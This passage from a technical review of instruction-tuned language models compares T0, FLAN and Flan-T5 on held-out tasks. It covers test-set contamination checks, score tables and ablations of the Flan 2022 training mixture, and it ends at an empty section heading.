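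Question answering is harder to separate from other tasks, because almost anything can be phrased as a question. ReCoRD is officially a reading-comprehension dataset, but all its questions require working out what a gap in the text refers to, which is coreference. T0 was not trained on it, but only because it belongs to SuperGLUE. Webson and colleagues considered it impractical to inspect every question-answering dataset for hidden coreference or entailment items.

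They also concede that grouping tasks by format is a compromise. They write that content is in principle the better criterion, because most people would regard a history exam and a physics exam as different tasks, whatever the form of the questions. But categories based on content are hard to define, since datasets labelled "commonsense" range from DIY instructions and American customs to graduate-level theorems. Their own scheme is also inconsistent. They assign ARC to multiple-choice question answering in their discussion, but their list of datasets has it under closed-book question answering, where a model answers without a passage.

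### Test text in the pretraining data

A task left out of instruction tuning can still appear in the pretraining data. To check, Webson and colleagues searched C4, the web text behind T5, for passages from their test sets. They cut each test input into blocks of 16 tokens and looked for exact matches. Any shared passage of 32 tokens contains at least one complete block, so the search finds all such passages and some shorter ones. They then inspected the matches by hand.

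| Test text | Items with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI premises | 337 of 1,000 | 33.7% |
| ANLI hypotheses | 6 of 1,000 | 0.6% |
| RTE premises | 329 of 3,000 | 11.0% |
| RTE hypotheses | 156 of 3,000 | 5.2% |
| HellaSwag | 912 of 10,000 | 9.1% |
| WSC | 4 of 146 | 2.7% |
| WiC | 20 of 1,400 | 1.4% |
| CB | 1 of 250 | 0.4% |
| StoryCloze | 3 of 1,871 | 0.2% |
| Winogrande | 0 of 1,767 | 0% |

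Matches in the premises are not very worrying, because dataset builders often took premises from the web, and a familiar premise does not reveal whether a newly written hypothesis follows from it. Matches in the RTE hypotheses are slightly more worrying. Most are short factual statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", and knowing that a hypothesis is true makes "yes" a good guess.

HellaSwag is the held-out test most exposed to contamination from pretraining data. Its items ask how a passage continues, and the original web page contains both the passage and its true ending. Webson and colleagues note that the multiple-choice format stops the model from reciting the ending. That protection is limited when rank classification compares the endings themselves, because the model is likely to give a higher probability to text it saw in pretraining.

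LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, shows how contamination can distort comparisons between models. Brown and colleagues estimated that 57% of its test examples appeared in GPT-3's training data. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 72.5% on it, while T0 scored 18.7% on the standard version and 40.5% with GPT-3's prompt and version of the data. Webson and colleagues suspect that the overlap explains part of the remaining gap. They left LAMBADA out of T0's main evaluation because of this overlap and because it requires an open-ended answer.

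Wei and colleagues used a different check for FLAN. They removed every test item that shared a sequence of roughly 13 words with the pretraining data, then compared the score on the remaining clean items with the score on the full set. On RTE, 183 of 277 items were clean, and the two scores were 84.2 and 84.1. Among the datasets with a reasonable number of clean items, only PIQA and ReCoRD scored more than 1% lower on them, and both involve choosing a continuation. The check is much less informative for ANLI because only 14 of the 1,000 items in its first round were clean, and a score based on so few items can easily be 13 points off by chance. So few were clean probably because the pretraining data included a recent copy of Wikipedia.

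Both checks look for test items, but a model may also have been trained on other examples of the task. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) distinguish test data contamination, where the pretraining data contains the test items with their labels, from task contamination, where it contains training examples of the task. Task contamination means the test is no longer zero-shot, even if every test item is new.

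One study measured task contamination by comparing datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. It tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to LLaMA and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets and recorded whether each model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. Of the 192 combinations, 136 involved a dataset older than the training data. The models beat the baseline significantly more often on these older datasets, which included RTE, CB, COPA and WiC. They rarely had a statistically significant lead on datasets released after their training data was collected.

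Li and Flanigan found no relation between a dataset's release year and how well a finetuned model did on it, which suggests that newer datasets aren't simply harder. They also searched for task examples directly and found 33 examples of RTE's task in Vicuna's finetuning data. Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on RTE than LLaMA, the model it was built from. But Alpaca, also built from LLaMA, gained 24.2 points on a dataset for which they found no examples. The comparison by date is the stronger evidence, though Li and Flanigan call it imprecise, since other changes over time could also raise scores.

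They did not test T0 or Flan-T5. Their result is mainly a reason to distrust T0's absolute scores, because all four of those older datasets are among its tests. T0's gain over T5+LM is more reliable. Both models share the same pretraining text, so contamination in that text cannot by itself explain a difference between them, although tuning might help a model use what it had already learned.

### Does similarity between training and test examples explain the transfer?

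*The Right Time Matters* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2024) argues that zero-shot generalisation is a form of similarity-based generalisation, in which success depends on how closely individual training examples resemble the test examples. On this view, the boundaries between tasks matter less than that resemblance, and human-defined tasks are the wrong unit for studying zero-shot generalisation.

Their main experiments used LLaMA-2-7B, a decoder-only model from Meta, and Flan-mini, a collection drawn from the original FLAN data, P3 and several sets of chatbot conversations. They set aside 225 of Flan-mini's tasks for testing and trained on the other 1,600. They used a separate model to turn each example into a vector, and measured the similarity of two examples by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They then changed the order of LLaMA's training examples.

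The loss on the test tasks fell faster and further than with a random order when the examples most similar to the test set came first, and more slowly when the least similar came first. Sorting individual examples worked better than sorting whole tasks. In another experiment, two runs began with the same kind of dissimilar data. Their losses separated after about 950 steps, when one run reached similar examples and improved while the other continued with dissimilar ones.

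This is good evidence that similar examples help, but weaker evidence that similarity is the whole explanation. He et al. split Flan-mini's tasks at random, so one NLI dataset could be in training while another was in the test set. T0 and FLAN were designed to prevent this overlap, which makes similarity more likely to matter. He et al. also measured loss rather than accuracy, and loss can fall because a model has learned the usual length and wording of the answers. They acknowledge that they ran few experiments on a single model and that their similarity measure lacks a strong theoretical basis.

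Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that the kind of similarity between training and test items matters. They studied semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test item but different wording. An exact-match search like the one for T0 misses these. They searched the whole post-training dataset of Olmo 3, an open model, and then finetuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on natural and artificial duplicates.

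Finetuning on duplicates of some benchmark items also raised scores on other items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, the effect was about as large as with exact copies, or larger. Non-duplicates with similar vectors produced no such gain, so a shared topic was not enough. This limits what He and colleagues' measure can explain, since two examples can have similar vectors without posing the same problem.

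The finding makes it more doubtful that MMLU was unseen for Flan-T5, even though the MMLU tasks were removed from the training data. A school science question in ARC might test the same fact as an MMLU question in different words, and it would remain in the training data after the MMLU tasks were removed. T0's NLI tests look less vulnerable to this overlap, because T0's training data contained no NLI datasets and a duplicate would need the same premise, hypothesis and judgement.

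Checks for overlap between training and test data have become broader since 2021. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on models that work through a computer's command line, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looks for exact passages, near-duplicates and similarities in meaning. The T0 team searched only C4, and only for exact matches, so they did not test whether the 39 instruction-tuning datasets contained reworded versions of the test items.

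## What did T0 and the first FLAN model achieve on held-out tasks?

Instruction tuning raised the median score of T5+LM on all eleven of T0's held-out datasets. On four of them, the model went from near chance to fairly accurate, while on the other seven T0 was only modestly above chance. FLAN gained most on NLI, question answering and translation, and very little on tasks that amount to continuing a text.

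### T0 and the same model without tuning

The table gives the median scores that Webson and colleagues report for T5+LM and T0, both with 11 billion parameters and tested on the same prompts. Because chance levels differ, it also shows what fraction of the gap between chance and a perfect score T0 covers. The last column gives zero-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, where Wei and colleagues list them.

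| Test set | Chance | T5+LM | T0 | Gain | Distance from chance to 100% covered by T0 | GPT-3, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 50 | 48.9 | 94.7 | 45.8 | 89% | 83.2 |
| COPA | 50 | 55.0 | 90.8 | 35.8 | 82% | 91.0 |
| CB | 33.3 | 33.9 | 78.6 | 44.7 | 68% | 46.4 |
| RTE | 50 | 51.8 | 81.2 | 29.4 | 62% | 63.5 |
| WSC | 50 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 6.7 | 29% | – |
| Winogrande | 50 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 9.8 | 21% | 70.2 |
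| ANLI, round 1 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 44.7 | 11.8 | 17% | 34.6 |
| WiC | 50 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 7.0 | 14% | – |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 42.4 | 8.6 | 14% | 34.5 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 27.7 | 33.7 | 6.0 | 12% | 78.9 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 39.4 | 6.5 | 9% | 35.4 |

T5+LM, the untuned model, never scores more than eight points above chance, so most of T0's ability on these tests appeared during instruction tuning. On StoryCloze, T5+LM scores slightly below the 50% expected by chance, while T0 picks the wrong ending in only about one story in 19. On the second round of ANLI, however, T0 scores only about six points above chance.

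Most of the small gains are too large to be sampling error, though the model still does poorly on these tests. The first round of ANLI has 1,000 items, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, and HellaSwag has about 10,000 items, so its standard error is smaller.

RTE, CB and ANLI all test NLI, but T0 covers more than 60% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy on the first two and only 9% to 17% on ANLI, which is deliberately difficult. What T0 learned about comparing two sentences is enough for ordinary items but fails on most of the hard ones, so whether it "generalises to NLI" depends on the dataset.

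Ordinary finetuning still does better. An 11-billion-parameter T5 finetuned on each dataset's own examples scores 92.5 on RTE and 94.8 on COPA, according to figures Wei and colleagues collected. T0 comes within about 11 points on RTE and 4 on COPA without any examples of either task. On the first round of ANLI, it is well behind even BERT-large, a far smaller model from 2018 that scores 57.4 after finetuning. Webson and colleagues also describe T0 as significantly behind traditionally finetuned models.

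### The comparison with GPT-3

T0 equals or beats GPT-3 on nine of the eleven datasets, with about a sixteenth as many parameters. It trails on Winogrande and HellaSwag. The two models effectively tie on COPA, and T0's widest leads are on CB (32 points) and RTE (18 points). GPT-3 scores within about two points of chance on all three rounds of ANLI.

Wei and colleagues, following a suggestion in the GPT-3 paper, think GPT-3 is weak at NLI because NLI examples rarely occur naturally in web text. A prompt for a model trained only to continue text has to present the task as text to continue, for example by adding "true, false, or neither?" after the second sentence. T0 and FLAN had been trained to answer direct questions about a text, so their prompts could ask whether one sentence follows from the other.

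Comparing GPT-3's score on a single prompt per dataset with T0's median scores probably favours GPT-3, as the retest on RTE suggests. But T0 has an advantage too, because its test prompts come from P3, the same collection as its training prompts. It had not been trained on the test prompts or tasks, but it had been trained on hundreds of other prompts that the same contributors wrote under the same guidelines.

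GPT-3 also does much better on some of these tests when its prompt includes solved examples. With 32 examples, it scores 82.1 on CB, above T0's zero-shot median. With 50 examples on ANLI, it scores 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 in the three rounds, below T0 every time. GPT-3's low zero-shot score on CB therefore came largely from failing to infer the task from the prompt, whereas its ANLI scores probably reflect a weakness at the task itself.

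### Why HellaSwag improved without its instruction

GPT-3 leads T0 by 45 points on HellaSwag, and much of that gap comes from the prompt. Suppose an item begins "A man kneels beside his bicycle and takes off the front wheel. He". If the prompt contains only those words, rank classification compares the probabilities the model assigns to each ending as the next piece of text, which is what language models are trained to predict in pretraining.

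Adding an instruction to choose the most sensible ending turns the scene into part of a question, so the correct ending comes after the question instead of directly after the scene. The instruction gives the model no information it needs and makes the text less like a natural passage.

When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions, T0's median on HellaSwag rose from 33.7 to 57.9, close to FLAN's 56.4, with no change to the model's parameters. Wei and colleagues had similarly found that adding the list of permitted answers lowered FLAN's scores on HellaSwag, Winogrande and three other datasets in which the model completes a text, so they reported results without the list.

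The score of 33.7 thus understates what T0 knows about everyday scenes. But 57.9 is still 21 points below GPT-3, and it doesn't measure instruction following, because the prompt no longer contains an instruction. Some of the improvement over chance may also predate instruction tuning; checking this would require T5+LM's score on the same bare prompts. On LAMBADA, whose standard form also has no instruction, T5+LM predicted the last word correctly 6.2% of the time and T0 18.7%, which suggests that instruction tuning can improve plain continuation as well.

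Part of GPT-3's ten-point lead on Winogrande may come from the method of testing. According to an early version of the T0 paper, GPT-3's evaluation used a specialised format and scoring procedure for that task.

### FLAN's gains by type of task

With its best prompt, FLAN beats zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The other five are COPA (a tie), PIQA, HellaSwag, ReCoRD and WSC273, which all test commonsense or coreference. The wins depend less on prompt selection than FLAN's individual scores do. If FLAN is scored by its mean over all prompts instead, it still wins on all of the 20 except Winogrande.

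A comparison with GPT-3 mixes the effect of tuning with differences in pretraining, so FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, is a better reference. In *Introducing FLAN*, Google's announcement of the work, Bosma and Wei (2021) report that FLAN improved on zero-shot prompting of LaMDA-PT in 21 of the 25. The next table shows some of these results, with FLAN's scores averaged over prompts. It also includes LaMDA-PT's few-shot scores, which help to show what the tuning added. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

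| Test set | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 34.6 |
| CB | 42.9 | 34.8 | 64.1 | 46.4 |
| RTE | 73.3 | 70.8 | 78.3 | 63.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 81.0 | 79.7 | 80.2 | 60.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science, four options) | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science, four options) | 42.0 | 49.4 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
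| Natural Questions (no passage given) | 3.2 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 21.2 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 27.2 |

With no examples, LaMDA-PT scores 7.2 on translating French and FLAN scores 35.5, but five solved examples bring LaMDA-PT within a point of FLAN. Natural Questions follows the same pattern. In these cases the base model already had the ability, and instruction tuning let it do the task without examples, which is useful but a smaller change than the zero-shot scores suggest.

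By contrast, solved examples did not help LaMDA-PT on any of the three NLI datasets in the table, while instruction tuning added 5 to 21 points. On OpenBookQA, examples added 9 points and tuning added 36. On these datasets, FLAN more plausibly learned something in training that prompting alone did not bring out, although the other multiple-choice and yes/no tasks in its training data may account for part of the gain.

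On BoolQ, FLAN beats GPT-3 by almost 20 points, but its average is slightly below that of LaMDA-PT, the base model it was tuned from. The lead therefore comes from the base model rather than from tuning, so a win over GPT-3 does not by itself show that tuning helped.

### Where FLAN did not improve

FLAN outperformed LaMDA-PT on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets. Its score was 12.7 points higher on StoryCloze, but only 0.6 points higher on each of COPA and PIQA, less than the standard deviation across prompts. Scores on HellaSwag, Winogrande and WSC273 fell by a point or less, and the ReCoRD score fell from 87.8 to 67.8.

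Wei and colleagues explain this by the form of the tasks. When a task already consists of finishing a sentence or paragraph, as in pretraining, instructions are "largely redundant" and training on them adds little. This explanation fits the five datasets whose scores barely moved, and T0's result on HellaSwag supports it. It does not explain the 20-point drop on ReCoRD, since a redundant instruction should leave a score roughly unchanged. It also does not explain the improvement on StoryCloze, because choosing an ending for a story is as close to pretraining as any task in the group.

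T0's gains on COPA and StoryCloze differ from FLAN's mainly because the two models started from different scores, so T0's gains of 36 points on COPA and 46 on StoryCloze need not contradict the explanation. The table below gives the mean score over prompts for both tuned models.

| Test set | T5+LM → T0 (11 billion) | LaMDA-PT → FLAN (137 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 53.0 → 80.8 | 73.3 → 78.3 |
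| CB | 34.3 → 70.1 | 42.9 → 64.1 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 32.9 → 43.6 | 39.6 → 47.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 33.8 → 38.7 | 39.9 → 43.9 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.8 → 41.3 | 39.3 → 47.0 |
| COPA | 54.9 → 90.0 | 90.0 → 90.6 |
| StoryCloze | 48.2 → 92.4 | 79.5 → 92.2 |
| HellaSwag | 27.0 → 33.6 | 57.0 → 56.4 |
| Winogrande | 50.7 → 59.9 | 68.3 → 67.3 |

T0 and FLAN score within a point of each other on COPA and StoryCloze. T0 gained more from tuning because its base model, T5+LM, started near chance, while FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, already scored well. Part of the gap between the base models comes from the prompts, since only LaMDA-PT was tested on prompts written for an untuned model. The gain from tuning is therefore a poor measure of how good a tuning recipe is when the base models and their prompts differ.

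FLAN clearly outperforms T0 on ANLI, Winogrande and HellaSwag, while T0 does better on RTE and CB. Webson and colleagues suggest that T5's masked-span pretraining and their more varied prompts helped T0 compete with a model more than ten times its size. The published comparison cannot separate those causes, because the training data and held-out tasks also differed. FLAN's smaller versions, up to 8 billion parameters, got worse on held-out tasks after tuning, so its results at 137 billion do not apply to a model of T0's size.

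Wei and colleagues also tried FLAN as a starting point for prompt tuning, Lester and colleagues' method of training vectors that are placed in front of the input. For each test they used a FLAN model that had not trained on the test task's cluster. With 32 labelled examples, prompt tuning scored 83.0 on RTE with FLAN and 52.4 with LaMDA-PT. On CB it scored 87.5 with FLAN and 55.4 with LaMDA-PT. With the full training sets, the RTE scores were 91.7 with FLAN and 82.0 with LaMDA-PT. The benefit of instruction tuning therefore extends beyond reading instructions in English, since the learned vectors are not worded instructions.

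### More prompts for each dataset

To find out what produced T0's gains, Webson and colleagues kept the 39 datasets fixed and trained versions with different numbers of prompt templates per dataset. One version had a single template for each dataset. Another had every template for the dataset's original task, 5.7 on average. T0 had all the templates, including those that change the task, 8.03 on average. T5+LM serves as the version with no templates.

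| Test set | 0 templates | 1 template | 5.7 templates | 8.03 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 48.9 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| COPA | 55.0 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 90.8 |
| CB | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| WiC | 50.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 57.2 |
| HellaSwag | 27.7 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 33.7 |
| Average of all 11 medians | 43.2 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 62.5 |

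Training with a single template per dataset accounts for 14 of the 19 points that T0 gained on average. Using all the templates instead of one raised the median on all eleven datasets, which is good evidence that variety helps, but the average rise was only about five points. Almost half of that rise came from CB, which has only 56 items, and without CB the average rise is three points.

Increasing the number of templates from 5.7 to 8.03 had a less consistent effect. Medians rose on eight of the eleven datasets in the paper's full results (nine according to its text) and fell on COPA, StoryCloze and HellaSwag. The extra templates are the ones that alter the task, so a gain could come from more wordings or from what are in effect new tasks.

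The team collected so many templates partly to make the model less sensitive to wording. Training with one template per dataset raised the median scores but did not noticeably narrow the interquartile range across prompts. On seven of the eleven datasets, the range was narrower with all the templates than with one. A user of T0 can therefore expect a better score from a typical prompt and, on most tests, a somewhat more predictable one.

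A narrow spread across prompts is useful only if the scores are good. The nine GPT-3 prompts that did badly on RTE had an interquartile range of only 1.3 points because nearly all of them scored close to chance. A tuned model's spread can widen as the model improves, because only some prompts start to work.

In FLAN's version of this experiment, Wei and colleagues trained with 1, 4 or 10 templates per dataset. Adding templates had a very small effect when each cluster contained one dataset, and none when it contained four. The researchers had expected more templates to stop the model from overfitting to particular wordings, and suggest that models of this size may not easily overfit to a single task. Webson and colleagues think their prompts helped more because they were more varied, whereas FLAN's always introduced the answer choices in the same way. The two results differ less than this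 suggests, because T0 also got most of its benefit from the first template.

### More datasets and more kinds of task

The five NLI test sets are the best basis for comparing T0 with T0+ and T0++, because NLI stayed held out for all three.

| Test set | T0 (39 datasets) | T0+ (49) | T0++ (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 44.7 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 44.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 42.4 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
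| CB | 78.6 | 71.4 | 83.9 |
| RTE | 81.2 | 65.0 | 84.8 |
| Average | 57.3 | 52.9 | 61.9 |

When the team went from T0's 39 datasets to 49, the median fell on three of the five test sets, according to the paper's full results. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that all five medians rose. The median on RTE fell by 16 points, far more than sampling error on its 277 items would explain. With 55 datasets, all five medians were higher than T0's.

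The kind of data added may explain the dip and the recovery. Nine of the ten datasets that T0+ adds are for question answering, which already made up more than half of T0's training data. T0++ then adds word sense disambiguation and coreference, along with BoolQ, whose yes/no questions about a passage resemble RTE prompts. This is a guess from three training mixtures, and some of the drop on RTE might be due to chance in a single training run. The results do not support a rule that each additional dataset helps.

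Training on more datasets also did little to reduce sensitivity to prompt wording. The interquartile range across prompts narrowed on one of the five test sets from T0 to T0+, and on two of five from T0+ to T0++. Webson and colleagues attribute part of this to prompts that always do badly, which widen the spread when the other prompts improve.

Wei and colleagues varied the number of task clusters instead. They held out NLI, commonsense and closed-book question answering, then trained on one cluster, then two, and so on up to seven, starting with the cluster that had the most datasets.

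| Clusters in training | Latest cluster added | Total datasets | Average held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarisation | 11 | 49.9 |
| 2 | Translation | 20 | 55.0 |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 26 | 59.3 |
| 4 | Sentiment analysis | 30 | 59.2 |
| 5 | Text from structured data | 34 | 60.8 |
| 6 | Coreference | 37 | 61.9 |
| 7 | A final small cluster | 39 | 63.5 |

The average rose by 13.6 points, and every cluster except sentiment analysis contributed. Scores were still rising at seven clusters, which gave researchers a reason to try much larger collections. But the number of datasets grew along with the number of clusters. The clusters were also added in a fixed order, so their gains can't be used to rank them by usefulness. Reading comprehension added 4.3 points, but it might have added more if it had come first or less if it had come last.

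A further experiment kept the seven clusters fixed and compared one dataset per cluster with up to four. The larger set improved the held-out average by almost 10%. Additional datasets can help even when they add no new kind of task, at least when a model starts with only one dataset per cluster. T0 already had 21 question-answering datasets before the team added nine more, which may be why it benefited much less.

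## What did Flan-T5 add, and how much did each change contribute?

Flan-T5 differs from T0 in its tasks, its prompt types and the weights of its data sources, so comparing the two released models cannot show which change mattered. Longpre and colleagues instead started from the same 3-billion-parameter T5+LM each time and changed only the instruction tuning. Flan 2022 scored highest on most tests, leading by about 4 points on zero-shot MMLU and by much more when the prompt contained solved examples. It is harder to say how much each ingredient contributed.

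### One pretrained model, four collections

The three older collections were Flan 2021 (the data behind the first FLAN model), all of P3 (the prompt pool that supplied T0's training data) and Super-NaturalInstructions. Each cell below gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score. The held-in column shows the average across eight question-answering and NLI validation sets.

| Collection | Held-in tasks | MMLU | BBH |
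|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| P3 | 70.5 / 62.8 | 46.1 / 34.1 | 26.0 / 30.8 |
| Flan 2021 | 68.4 / 56.3 | 41.4 / 34.8 | 28.1 / 28.3 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50.3 / 42.2 | 35.6 / 31.1 | 10.4 / 15.6 |

On zero-shot MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, the model tuned on P3 beat chance by more than four-fifths as much as the model tuned on Flan 2022. The model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions scored lowest even though that collection has 1,616 tasks, so the number of tasks in a collection is a poor guide to its value.

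On zero-shot BBH, Flan 2022 scored about the same as P3 and 1.9 points below Flan 2021. With solved examples in the prompt, however, it led the next best collection by 8.5 points on BBH and 17.6 on MMLU.

The few-shot comparison favours Flan 2022, because the older collections mainly prepare a model for zero-shot prompts. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the P3 model's MMLU score by 12 points. T0 has the same weakness. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a paper on instruction-tuned versions of Meta's OPT models, reports that a T0 variant scored 80.2 on RTE with no examples and 47.3, slightly below chance, with five.

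### Removing one ingredient at a time

Longpre and colleagues then retrained the model four times, leaving out a different ingredient each time.

| Version | Held-in tasks | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 73.3 / 73.2 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| Without few-shot templates | 72.5 / 62.2 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |
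| Without mixture balancing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |
| Without input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |

Every removal lowered the MMLU score. The zero-shot drops of 2.8, 3.0, 4.9 and 8.6 points total 19.3, but the full mixture beats P3 by only 4.2, so the drops can't be added together as separate contributions. Each version has a single score with no error range, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

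Removing the few-shot templates is the easiest change to interpret because it keeps the same tasks and alters only how the prompts present them. Removing the chain-of-thought data takes away both a set of reasoning problems and a type of prompt, so either could explain the drop. The result for mixture balancing depends partly on the alternative weighting, because a poor alternative would make the chosen weights look more valuable.

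Removing input inversion produced the largest drop, but the experiment removed only the inverted tasks that Longpre and colleagues had added to the dialogue, program and chain-of-thought data. The inverted tasks in the older collections stayed in the mixture, so 41.7 is not the score of a model trained without any inversion. The zero-shot held-in average did not change, perhaps because the extra inversions add variety that helps mainly on unfamiliar tasks.

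### Few-shot training prompts and zero-shot scores

Longpre and colleagues found that training on a mix of zero-shot and few-shot prompts improved performance on both. They had expected a trade-off, especially in a model this small, since training on few-shot prompts would presumably leave less practice with zero-shot ones. Making just 5% of the training prompts few-shot clearly improved zero-shot scores, and making 10% few-shot raised them by more than two points. Including at least 10% zero-shot prompts likewise improved few-shot scores. The best mixtures had anywhere from 10% to 90% few-shot prompts, so the exact proportion matters much less than including both kinds.

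Why this works is unclear. Solved examples may help the model learn what a task requires, and that knowledge may carry over to prompts without examples. The more varied layouts might also stop the model from relying on one format.

Training without few-shot templates gave better results on some zero-shot tests. The BBH score was 1.4 points higher, and the average on five sets of reasoning problems was 38.9 instead of 35.8. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that mixing prompt types in training gives stronger performance in all settings.

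A model trained with a fixed number of examples per prompt can perform worse when given a different number, even a larger one. Wang and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model descended from T5+LM, on Super-NaturalInstructions with two examples per prompt. When Iyer and colleagues tested it on three groups of held-out tasks, it averaged 46.1 with no examples, 65.3 with two and 58.4 with five. Flan 2022 varies the number of examples, which should make models trained on it less dependent on a particular number.

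Iyer and colleagues got less favourable results with mixed prompts on the 30-billion-parameter OPT. When about a third of the training prompts contained up to five solved examples, the average zero-shot score fell from 44.7 to 43.8 and the five-shot score from 56.0 to 53.8. With examples in only 7.5% of the prompts, the five-shot score fell further, to 51.6.

When a prompt contained examples, the tuned models often made errors because they stopped keeping to the required output format. They seemed to have overfitted to the separator between examples, which was always three line breaks, and changing it at test time greatly reduced the problem. Flan 2022 varied its separators, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Iyer and colleagues also found that training on prompts with examples raised MMLU and BBH scores by 2 to 3 points, but they left it out of their final models because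 it hurt performance on tasks that require written answers.

### Leaving out one data source at a time

The runs that guided Longpre and colleagues' choice of source weights started from equal weights for all the sources.

| Source left out | Held-in tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| P3 data not already in Flan 2021 | 63.2 | 44.7 |
| Flan 2021 | 55.3 | 45.7 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 65.9 | 46.8 |
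| Chain-of-thought data | 65.6 | 46.8 |
| Program synthesis | 66.9 | 46.8 |
| Dialogue | 65.4 | 47.1 |
| None, with the chosen weights | 66.4 | 48.1 |

Removing the P3 data or Flan 2021 lowered MMLU scores the most, while removing any other source lowered them by half a point or less. Removing Flan 2021 had a far larger effect on the held-in tasks, where scores fell by almost 10 points. A source may be useful even if removing it causes only a small drop, because the remaining sources may overlap with it. Super-NaturalInstructions, for example, shares many of its underlying datasets with the others.

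These figures make the large effect of input inversion hard to explain. Leaving out any one of the dialogue, program or chain-of-thought sources lowered the MMLU score by at most 0.5 points, yet removing only the inverted versions of that data lowered it by 8.6. The two experiments used different weights, and the first removed only one source at a time. Neither difference obviously accounts for the gap, though variation between training runs might. The evidence that inversion helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of its effect.

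The value of balancing is also uncertain. Replacing equal weights with the chosen ones added 0.8 points here, compared with 4.9 in the earlier experiment. Iyer and colleagues independently found that Flan 2021 and P3 were among the most useful sources, which supports giving them large weights. But they disagreed about dialogue. Making dialogue just 0.5% of OPT's training data lowered the average zero-shot score by 1.2 points, again because the model followed the required format less strictly.

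### Flan-T5 and OPT-IML

The comparison with OPT-IML-Max drew the most attention to Flan-T5's efficiency. Iyer and colleagues tuned OPT-IML-Max, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 1,991 tasks and tested both it and Flan-T5 themselves. RAFT, in the last column, is a set of practical text-classification tasks.

| Model | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, 5 examples | BBH, 3 examples | RAFT, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
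| OPT 175B, untuned | 27.3 | 34.2 | 30.2 | 63.2 |
| OPT-IML-Max 175B | 49.1 | 47.1 | 35.7 | 79.3 |
| T0++ 11B | 46.7 | 33.7 | 13.0 | 56.8 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 53.7 | 54.9 | 45.3 | 79.5 |

Flan-T5 clearly outperformed OPT-IML-Max on MMLU and BBH with a sixteenth of the parameters, and the two models tied on RAFT. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, even the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 50.3 on zero-shot MMLU, slightly above OPT-IML-Max.

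The Flan collection can't be credited with the whole difference, because the pretrained models differ too. T5 was trained on a trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion. OPT 175B still used about three times as much pretraining compute, measured roughly as parameters multiplied by tokens, but it was trained on far less text for its size. The pretraining text and the architecture also differed. Iyer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that encoder-decoder models gain more from finetuning than decoder-only models of similar size.

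Two comparisons suggest that the pretrained model matters a great deal. A 3-billion-parameter T5+LM tuned only on P3 scored 46.1 on zero-shot MMLU, while the 30-billion-parameter OPT-IML-Max, tuned on a much broader collection, scored 46.3. On the held-out tests from the T0 paper, an 11-billion-parameter T0 variant averaged 53.8 and OPT-IML 175B averaged 53.2. T5-based models therefore matched much larger OPT models even before Flan 2022.

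The choice of tasks probably explains little of the difference between OPT-IML and Flan 2022, since Longpre and colleagues estimate that 94% of OPT-IML's tasks also appear in Flan 2022. They suspect that templates and mixed prompt types matter more, but they have no experiment that isolates the templates. The two collections also weighted their sources differently. OPT-IML drew 45% of its mixture from P3 and 20% from Flan 2021, whereas Flan 2022 drew more from Flan 2021 than from P3.

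### Tests by other researchers

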